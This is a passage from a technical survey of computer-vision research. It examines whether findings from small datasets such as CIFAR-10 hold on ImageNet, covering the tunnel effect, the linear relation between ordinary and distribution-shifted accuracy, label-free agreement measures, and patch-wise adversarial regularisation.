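| Network | Training data | Layer where the probe reaches 95% of final accuracy | Share of the network's depth |
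|---|---|---|---|
| 13-layer MLP | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 36% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 85% |

In the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of each class clustered together while the class centres moved apart. The numerical rank of the features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably, fell to about ten, the number of classes. That is enough to separate those classes but leaves little information for separating anything else.

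Masarczyk and colleagues measured the effect on transfer by taking networks trained on CIFAR-10 and training probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Transfer accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values badly reduced accuracy on the original task. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full network if they were at least as deep as the full network's extractor.

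Two of their results suggested that the effect might be weaker elsewhere. First, networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, though enlarging the training set without adding classes did not shorten them. Second, transfer accuracy fell least on STL-10, a set of ImageNet photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This was the transfer test most like a covariate shift, because most of the objects are familiar and only the source of the photographs changes.

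### A test with larger images and more classes

All these experiments used 32-by-32 images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether the tunnel effect was specific to such data. They trained 64 networks of eight designs from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer (ViT) families. Fifty-two were trained on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) or parts of it, eight on CIFAR-100, and four on CIFAR-10.

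The study measured each network's transfer accuracy on eight datasets, including ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-Sketch. The others were birds (CUB-200), flowers, aircraft, pets, STL-10, whichever CIFAR dataset the network had not trained on, and NINCO, a set of objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

Their main measure is the share of transfer accuracy that survives to the end of the network:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

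Here a_p is the transfer accuracy of a probe on the penultimate layer, just before the network's own classifier, and a_m is the highest transfer accuracy at any layer. If the best layer reaches 50% and the penultimate layer 40%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy, whereas a network with no tunnel retains 100%.

A weak network can also score well on this measure, because a network whose features are poor at every layer has little to lose. Harun and colleagues therefore used a second measure that rewards high accuracy on both datasets:

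A = (α_ID − c_ID) × (α_OOD − c_OOD)

where α is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of random guessing. A third measure was the correlation between the two accuracy curves across layers.

The next table gives the average share of transfer accuracy retained as they changed one aspect of the data or network at a time.

| Change | Transfer accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Training data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 (all 32 × 32 pixels) | 35.8%, 73.4%, 82.8% |
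| 10, 50, 100 classes (10,000 training images in total) | 29.6%, 68.7%, 79.6% |
| 100, 200, 500, 700 images per class (100 classes) | 79.6%, 74.3%, 78.0%, 77.2% |
| Image width of 32, 64, 128, 224 pixels | 68.6%, 69.8%, 77.3%, 78.4% |
| Without, with random crops and flips during training | 64.3%, 78.4% |
| VGG with 11, 17 layers | 89.2%, 69.4% |
| VGG with, without early shrinking of 32 × 32 images | 64.9%, 84.4% |

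The number of classes had the largest effect. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number and size of training images, yet networks trained on CIFAR-100 retained twice as much. The experiment with a fixed total of 10,000 images also supports this, and adding more images per class made little difference. Most of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 appeared even when the images were equally small, so low resolution can't be the main cause.

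The average for resolution combines opposite effects in the two types of network. Averaged over runs with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images), the two convolutional networks in this comparison retained 56.3% at 32 pixels and 80.5% at 224, while the vision transformer fell from 93.3% to 74.2%. Almost all of the transformer's decline came from the runs without augmentation, where it retained 92.0% at 32 pixels and 55.3% at 224. Its high figure at 32 pixels is also weak evidence about the quality of its features, since that network classified only 36% of ordinary ImageNet-100 test images correctly.

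Masarczyk and colleagues attributed the tunnel mainly to overparameterisation, but it played only a minor role when Harun and colleagues analysed all the variables together. Harun and colleagues also tested its effect directly by comparing an 11-layer VGG, which retained 87.2%, with a ResNet-34, which retained 62.8%. Those networks also differ in depth and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

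Training on ImageNet photographs was not enough to remove the tunnel. Harun and colleagues call a tunnel strong if the network retains less than 80%, and 39 of the 64 networks had one. Only 12 of the 64 were trained on CIFAR, so at least 27 of the 52 trained on ImageNet photographs had strong tunnels.

### ImageNet-R and full-scale ImageNet networks

The ImageNet-R results follow the same pattern. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-100 without augmentation retained 36% of its best ImageNet-R accuracy with 32-pixel images and 72% with 224-pixel images. With augmentation, the figures were 63% and 86%.

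Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some learned only from labelled images, while others began with self-supervised learning, which does not use labels.

| Network | Initial training | Retained on ImageNet-R | Retained on aircraft | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 92.0% | 37.3% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 (SwAV) | self-supervised | 83.1% | 58.1% | 86.2% |
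| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 98.2% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B V2 | self-supervised | 99.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| ViT-B | labels | 95.6% | 87.3% | 96.2% |
| ViT-B (DINO) | self-supervised | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B (MAE) | self-supervised | 98.5% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| ViT-B (MUGS) | self-supervised | 100.0% | 95.9% | 99.5% |

Six of the eight networks retained more than 95% on average, which Harun and colleagues count as having no tunnel. They describe the effect in the two ResNet-50s as weak, although 80% to 90% counts as medium on their own scale. This exception matters because ResNet-50 is a standard choice in ImageNet research, and Kang and colleagues used it to check for the drift towards a constant. The tunnel effect therefore also appears in ResNet-50, but it is much smaller than in CIFAR-10 networks, and it nearly disappears in the newer designs.

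These eight networks differ in architecture, augmentation and training method, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference removed the tunnel. But they are evidence against overparameterisation as the main cause. The ResNet-50s had about 20 parameters per training image, compared with 67 to 69 for the other six.

The loss in the label-trained ResNet-50 also depended heavily on the task. On ImageNet-R, a probe on the penultimate layer reached 47.0%, which implies about 51% at the best layer. On aircraft, it reached only 17.2%, compared with about 46% at the best layer. Losses were also large on flowers and birds, but the network retained 96.7% on NINCO, whose objects are outside ImageNet's classes. Unfamiliar classes are therefore not enough to cause a large loss. The later layers may mainly discard fine details that ImageNet's labels do not require, such as those that distinguish one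 aircraft model from another.

The ImageNet-R figures also need care because Harun and colleagues trained the probes on 24,000 ImageNet-R images and tested them on the other 6,000. A high score means that the features can separate renditions once a classifier has seen labelled examples. The network's original classifier, trained almost entirely on photographs, may still mislabel them, so a network without a tunnel could do badly on the usual ImageNet-R test.

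### Why methods developed on small datasets fail on ImageNet

Harun and colleagues suggest that the tunnel effect may explain why many algorithms tested only on "toy datasets" such as CIFAR-10 are ineffective on ImageNet. They list several areas where this has happened, including detecting unfamiliar images, estimating uncertainty and continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. They recommend using high-resolution datasets with at least 100 classes.

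The data strongly support the premise that CIFAR-10 networks have unusually compressed features. A method that relies on tight, widely separated clusters could work well on such a network and fail on one whose features are more spread out. But the experiments did not compare detection or uncertainty methods on networks with strong and weak tunnels to test whether the tunnel predicts failure. Other differences between the datasets, such as finer distinctions between classes, could also explain the failures. The tunnel explanation also does not easily account for methods that fail on ResNet-50, which still has a moderate tunnel.

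Continual learning is the only area on their list where they directly repeated a small-scale experiment. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each task. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel changed accuracy on the first task only slightly, from 92.0% to 92.5%. The tunnel seemed to compress features in the same way for both tasks.

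Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. The same exchange cut accuracy on the first task from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224-pixel images, and from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32-pixel images. The small-scale finding failed at both image sizes, so image size was not the reason. The experiment also changed the architecture and the number of classes, so it does not identify the cause. It shows that a finding about the tunnel can fail on ImageNet photographs, but not that the tunnel explains why other methods fail.

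### Predicting transfer from the shape of the features

If compressed features transfer poorly, measuring compression on ordinary images might show which networks will do badly on other data. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, first on CIFAR-10 networks and then on ImageNet networks.

They treat the penultimate-layer features of each class as a cloud of points. Their measures come from asking how many dimensions a random projection of the features needs for the clouds to remain linearly separable at least half the time. This critical number is

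N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + R⁻²)]

P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud spreads, and R, the effective radius, is the size of that spread. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. D, R and Ψ all give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

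In an invented example with two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 2 × 10 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the dimension D to 5 also halves N_crit, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that lower dimension and lower utility are both associated with worse transfer to new classes, which agrees with the tunnel effect. This relation applies only to trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy, since untrained networks have a high effective dimension but still transfer poorly.

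For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained five main designs with many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All the networks reached 88% to 95% accuracy on ordinary test images, but their transfer accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied much more. On a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report correlations between effective dimension and transfer accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the design. For accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. (One sentence on the poster says that larger values indicate failure, but these positive correlations show the opposite.)

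Chou and colleagues then applied the measures to 20 ImageNet architectures from PyTorch, a software library with two sets of trained weights for each. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that whichever weights had both higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better, and checked this with probes on nine other datasets. The measures predicted better transfer for the older weights in 14 architectures and for the newer weights in one, with no clear prediction for the other five.

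They report that 73% of the predictions were correct, compared with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. The 73% leaves out one of the 15 architectures with a verdict, which appears on the poster, and the 37% seems to cover all 20. Counting all 15 from the published accuracies gives a fairer comparison:

| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 97 of 135 (72%) |
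| Always the older weights | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always the newer weights) | 44 of 135 (33%) |

The geometric measures clearly beat ImageNet accuracy, but they only slightly beat the rule of choosing the older weights. Their whole advantage over that rule comes from one architecture, a Wide ResNet-50, where they correctly favoured the newer weights. The five architectures without a verdict give some further support. If the 37% does cover all 20, the newer weights won about half of the comparisons in those five, so the measures helped to identify where the older weights had an advantage. The measures did badly on the two largest vision transformers, where only 5 of their 18 predictions were correct.

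The direction of the relation thus held for most of the ImageNet architectures, but the relation was less predictive than the CIFAR-10 correlations might suggest. However, the link between compression and poor accuracy did not hold when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same ten classes. In that test, accuracy on ordinary test images was the best predictor, though an imperfect one.

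ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also keep the original classes, and neither was among the nine transfer datasets. A network with highly compressed features may therefore be a poor starting point for learning to recognise aircraft models but no worse than other networks at recognising a sketch of a frog.

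## The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift

Chou and colleagues found a link between models' accuracy on ordinary images and their accuracy on corrupted ones. The link also appears, often much more strongly, across thousands of other models. On a plot of each model's accuracy on ordinary images against its accuracy on shifted ones, the points often lie close to a single line. This is one of the few small-scale trends that researchers have retested with hundreds of ImageNet models.

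### New versions of two old test sets

In 2019, Recht and colleagues extended their replication of the CIFAR-10 test set to ImageNet. They built ImageNet-V2 by collecting 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, ten for each class, and giving crowd workers instructions based on the original ones. They then ran models from a decade of research on the old and new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

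The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy under shift, while the best ImageNet model lost 10.7. There were two reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers had tuned networks against the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so the networks might have fit the quirks of those images. Networks might also learn less robust features from CIFAR-10's small, uniform images than from ImageNet's varied ones.

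If years of tuning had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On each dataset, a straight line summarised the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new test sets. For example, AlexNet ranked 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both.

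The size of the drop on ImageNet depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose the new photographs. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each candidate showed the intended object. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues chose images that workers had selected about as often as those in the original validation set, and average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. It fell by 3.2 points when they used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 points when they used the most frequently selected images. All three versions came from the same pool, had correct labels and gave a good linear fit between original and new accuracy. The drop of about 12 points is therefore more a property of one test set than of ImageNet models in general.

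### The accuracy line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this pattern holds by training and testing more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours.

A straight line through raw percentages cannot hold over the full range of accuracies. The CIFAR-10 formula above, for example, gives zero accuracy on the new images to a model that scores 43% on the old ones. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. It is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The accuracy line is then

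Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

where *a* is the slope and *b* the intercept. The next table shows how closely the models followed this line. CIFAR-10.2 is a second replication of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (shrunken ImageNet photographs) | 949 | 0.991 |
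| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |

Miller and colleagues also stopped training CIFAR-10 models early, changed the training settings or used as little as 1% of the training images. These changes lowered accuracy on both the original test set and CIFAR-10.2, but the models stayed on the same line. Taori and colleagues reduced the ImageNet training set, cutting the number of images per class by a factor of up to 32 and, in a separate experiment, the number of classes from 1,000 to 125. The networks stayed on the ImageNet-V2 line in both experiments.

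Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give the fitted values for several of these lines. For ImageNet-V2, the slope is 0.946 and the intercept −0.309. ResNet-152 has an accuracy of 78.3% on the ordinary validation set, so the prediction for ImageNet-V2 is:

Φ⁻¹(0.783) = 0.782

0.946 × 0.782 − 0.309 = 0.431

Φ(0.431) = 66.7%

Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%.

Comparing the fitted values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is also fairer than comparing their raw slopes, 1.69 and 1.11. This table gives the accuracy under shift that each line predicts.

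| Accuracy on ordinary images | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 54.3% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| 75% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The predictions for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 differ by about two points at most, while those for the two CIFAR-10 replications differ by four or five. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet therefore changes the line less than switching between CIFAR-10 replications. The closeness of the CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 predictions may be partly a coincidence, because 75% accuracy is much harder to reach with 1,000 classes than with ten.

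The raw slopes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ mainly because CIFAR-10 models are more accurate. On the ImageNet-V2 line, an extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with about 1.1 extra points under shift for a model at 75%, an accuracy near that of many ImageNet models. The gain under shift would be about 1.7 points for a model at 95%, which is typical for CIFAR-10.

### Effective robustness

If better models automatically do better under shift, a higher score on shifted images is not enough to show that a new training method makes networks more robust. The method may only have made them more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line:

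ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy under shift expected from the line. Taori and colleagues call ρ the effective robustness. From the figures above, ρ for ResNet-152 on ImageNet-V2 is 67.0% − 66.7% = 0.3 points. They report 0.27, although they used a slightly different line, based on the logit transform ln(p/(1 − p)). ResNet-152 is thus about as robust as expected from its ordinary accuracy.

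A model can also have high effective robustness because it has become worse on ordinary images, which lowers its predicted accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a model's acc₂. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested has a relative robustness of −4.7 points on ImageNet-R. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

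### The line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted each line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift using only the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet's usual training set without any method meant to increase robustness. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and good on ObjectNet's household objects (0.95). It was looser on one set of video frames (0.83), perhaps because the labels matched ImageNet's classes poorly.

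Plots in an appendix cover ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Both follow the same broad trend as the other natural shifts, so standard models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on renditions and sketches. The appendix gives no r² for either fit, so their strength can't be compared numerically with the fits for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and CIFAR-10.2 (r² = 0.997).

Measured by effective robustness, models with other kinds of training fall much further from the line on renditions than on ImageNet-V2. Nearly every model in the testbed was within about two points of its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-R, some models trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points above the line, though their training images may have included renditions. One adversarially trained model, which used only ImageNet data, was 22.7 points above the line and had a relative robustness of 5.7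 points. Some models trained with augmentation were also well above the line.

Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24) and ImageNet-R (0.35). However, the correlation on ImageNet-R was 0.76 for models that used robustness methods other than adversarial training, so corruption tests may be informative when comparing similar methods.

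### Small gains in self-supervised models

A line fitted to models with very different accuracies may be of little help in choosing between two good ones. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, examined this problem for self-supervised learning, where new methods often beat their predecessors on ImageNet by about one point. They compared 12 methods, all using a ResNet-50 with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. These are five of their results:

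| Method | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| SimCLR | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

DINO ranked first on the validation set and on ImageNet-V2, but seventh on ImageNet-R and eighth on ImageNet-Sketch. MoCo rose from third place to first on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It was 0.7 points behind DINO on ordinary photographs and 6.9 points ahead on sketches. The variation between training runs that Jordan measured is far too small to explain that lead.

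The relation is looser on drawings. As a rough measure, in the full results for the 12 methods, validation accuracy explains 98% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only 45% on ImageNet-R and 40% on ImageNet-Sketch. Leaving out MoCo, the clearest outlier, raises the last two figures only to 51% and 43%.

These percentages come from the untransformed accuracies of only 12 models, whose validation accuracies span less than nine points. A wider range would probably give a tighter fit. For ImageNet-R, the comparison also uses accuracy on the full validation set instead of ImageNet-200. Neither problem explains why the same models' accuracy on ImageNet-V2 tracks their validation accuracy so closely. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that researchers should test self-supervised methods on several ImageNet variants, since validation accuracy alone can fail to show a method's strengths.

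### Finding the line without labels

Fitting an accuracy line normally requires labelled images from the shifted test set. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for neural networks. They took pairs of networks and measured their agreement, which is the share of images on which both predict the same class. This requires no labels. When accuracy under shift followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept:

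Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

Researchers can therefore estimate *a* and *b* from unlabelled images and use them to predict accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For ResNet-152, this gives a predicted accuracy of 68.7%, compared with the 67.0% that Recht and colleagues measured.

Baek and colleagues also developed a more elaborate version that directly uses each network's agreement with the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. The method worked less well on CIFAR-10.2 because the slopes of the two lines differed more there (0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy).

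Agreement also indicates when the accuracy line is unreliable. On two shifts where accuracy did not follow a clear line, agreement did not either. This link between agreement and accuracy seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same accuracy line as networks on foggy CIFAR-10 images, but their agreement follows a different line.

The result carries over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet photographs, but the appendix of *Agreement-on-the-Line* lists ImageNet-V2 as the only shifted test set for ImageNet models. It is uncertain whether agreement between models would also predict the linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Two networks that both rely on texture might give a drawing the same wrong label, which would make their agreement too high relative to their accuracy.

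In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) tested a related measure on renditions. They compared each network's prediction for an image with its prediction for an altered copy. If the two predicted classes match, the score is the geometric mean of the two confidences, √(p × p′). Otherwise it is zero. Across 150 ImageNet models, the average score for greyscale copies had a correlation with accuracy of 0.94 on ImageNet-R and 0.90 on the ordinary validation set. They also found a strong correlation for rotated copies, both on ImageNet and among 90 CIFAR-10 models. This suggests that researchers can rank models by their accuracy on renditions without labels, although this relation is different from the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift.

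### Shifts without a rising line

Under some shifts, accuracy has no linear relation to ordinary accuracy. The Camelyon17 dataset tests whether models can detect cancer in tissue images from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images.

Under other shifts, models with higher ordinary accuracy do no better than the rest. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on many datasets and tested them under shifts that included changes in the style of artwork. Among models fine-tuned on clip art, those that were more accurate on clip art were also more accurate on sketches. But models fine-tuned on infographics all did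 badly on quick drawings, however accurate they were on infographics. Whether accuracy on renditions rises with ordinary accuracy may therefore depend on how severe the change of style is.

Wenzel and colleagues found no trend in which accuracy under shift fell as ordinary accuracy rose, but Teney and colleagues did. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks pretrained for Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, longer training raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They then trained sets of 24 classifiers with an added penalty for relying on the same features as one another. This gave a wider range of models and made the falling trend much clearer.

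Accuracy under shift can fall as ordinary accuracy rises when a clue is helpful in the training data but misleading under shift. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the test images reverse the usual pairing of bird and background. A network that relies more on the background does better on familiar images and worse on shifted ones. Teney and colleagues studied Waterbirds and four other datasets, and found an inverse relation in four of the five.

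Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all the networks together, the points formed a near-vertical column and the falling trends were no longer visible. But this criticism does not overturn the results on CIFAR-10.2, where Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass and found that they stayed on the line throughout training.

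An average can also hide a falling trend within part of a test set. For example, if a better model gains 10 points on 80% of the images and loses 10 points on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 6 points. Teney and colleagues cite a real case from CIFAR-10, where Kaplun and colleagues found a subset of images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. ImageNet-R would be a natural place to look for such subsets because it includes many styles.

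Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that such errors can break the line or even reverse it when the inputs also contain many nuisance features (features irrelevant to the correct label). Roughly, a model may use those features to memorise wrong labels, which does little harm on familiar data but causes many errors once the features change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error under shift for linear classifiers. Label noise can't be enough by itself, since ImageNet's labels contain errors and models trained on it still follow the ImageNet-V2 line almost perfectly.

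How researchers select a test set can also make the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

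### Noise on small and large images

Gaussian noise gave one of the weakest relations on CIFAR-10, with an R² of 0.44. *Accuracy on the Line* offers an explanation based on a simplified problem with two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points. The shift moves the centres of the clouds in a partly random direction and multiplies their spread by a constant. If a linear classifier was chosen without knowledge of that direction, its probit-transformed accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a line. The deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

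The linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can fail if the shift also changes the shape of the data distribution. Ordinary Gaussian noise does this to CIFAR-10 images because it adds the same variation in every direction, while the images vary much more in some directions than others. When Miller and colleagues tested this idea by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² of the linear fit rose to 0.93.

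Miller and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10-C with ImageNet-C and found a more linear trend on ImageNet-C for every corruption. They had no explanation for the difference, but the comparison is good evidence about scale because both datasets use the same kinds of corruption. For synthetic corruptions, a researcher relying on CIFAR-10 results would have expected a looser relation on ImageNet than the study found.

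### Why there might be a line

Recht and colleagues describe a simple way for the line to arise, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ and every model has a skill *s*. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

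Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

The probit transform removes the outer Φ and leaves a linear function of skill. Each model has the same skill on both test sets, so its two transformed accuracies lie exactly on a line with

a = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and b = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

where 1 refers to the ordinary test set and 2 to the shifted one. If σ₁ is set to 1, the fitted line for ImageNet-V2 implies that its images are 0.46 units harder on average than the original ones and slightly more varied in difficulty (σ₂ = 1.11).

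This account assumes that models differ only in skill, so an image that is hard for one is hard for all of them. Mania and Sra's theory of the line, which Teney and colleagues summarise, rests on a similar but weaker assumption, that a less accurate model is unlikely to be right about an image that a more accurate one gets wrong. Mania and Sra also assume that each image has a similar probability of appearing in the ordinary and shifted data.

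Both assumptions are plausible for ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the original ones, but much less plausible for ImageNet-Sketch. The second assumption fails because almost none of the sketches could have come from ImageNet's collection process. The first is doubtful because two networks can classify photographs equally well while one relies more on texture and the other on shape. A single measure of skill cannot explain why MoCo was slightly worse than DINO on photographs but much better on sketches.

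The linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy therefore holds for ImageNet-V2 as it does for the CIFAR-10 replications, with a roughly similar slope and intercept. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, only the direction of the relation is well established. A large gain in accuracy on ordinary photographs usually comes with a gain on drawings, but a lead of one or two points on photographs is weak evidence that one model will beat another on drawings, especially if the two were trained in different ways.

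## Training methods developed on small images

Researchers often use MNIST and CIFAR-10 to develop training methods meant to raise a network above the accuracy line. The few methods with results on both small images and ImageNet still help on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, but usually by less than they do on small images.

### Penalising local clues

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), which discourages networks from relying on local patterns such as a patch of fur. They also tested PAR on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

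An early layer of a convolutional network produces a short list of features for each position in the image, and each list depends only on a small patch. PAR adds a second classifier, *h*, which predicts the label from one list at a time. Its average loss over all P positions is

L_patch = (1/P) Σ L(h(g(x)_p), y)

where g(x)_p is the list of features at position *p*. The patch classifier learns to make this loss small. The main network, made up of the early layers *g* and the remaining layers *f*, learns to minimise

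L(f(g(x)), y) − λ L_patch

The minus sign rewards the early layers for making the patch classifier fail, and λ sets how strongly. The later layers can still combine many patches, so the network can use the object's overall shape. Wang and colleagues trained each network normally before adding the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the patch classifier's accuracy then fell from about 20% to 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

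In the MNIST tests of PAR, each digit had one of three background patterns, and models trained on two patterns were tested on the third. In the harder version, one pattern always accompanied the digits 0 to 4 and another the digits 5 to 9, so the pattern was a misleading clue. PAR beat the competing methods in most of these tests. The CIFAR-10 tests changed the colour or texture of the test images. The third test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, with the sketches left out of training.

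| Test images | Network | Accuracy without PAR | Accuracy with PAR | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 88.1% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, inverted colours | ResNet-50 | 62.8% | 66.2% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, random filter | ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 47.0% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, radial filter | ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 63.8% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, average of the four | ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 6.6% |
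| PACS sketches | AlexNet | 54.0% | 62.6% | 19% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | AlexNet | 12.04% | 13.06% | 1.2% |

The PACS gain is probably inflated. Average accuracy over the four PACS styles rises by 4.3 points in Wang and colleagues' table, but the baseline comes from an earlier paper, and they put the improvement from adding PAR at 2%. The PACS networks also trained on paintings and cartoons, so sketches are closer to their training data than to that of a network trained only on photographs.

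The benefit therefore carries over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-Sketch, but it is smaller there in both percentage points and the share of errors removed. Part of the difference reflects how hard the sketches are for AlexNet, which still mislabels 87% of them after the improvement. The gains are closer on the probit scale used for accuracy lines, at 0.065 on CIFAR-10 and 0.049 on ImageNet-Sketch.

The two experiments also differed in their networks and training. PAR ran for 150 passes through CIFAR-10 and five through ImageNet, which come to similar totals of 7.5 million and 6.4 million images. The ImageNet baseline is a bigger problem. It was the original AlexNet, without five extra passes of ordinary training, so some of the one-point gain may come from the additional training.

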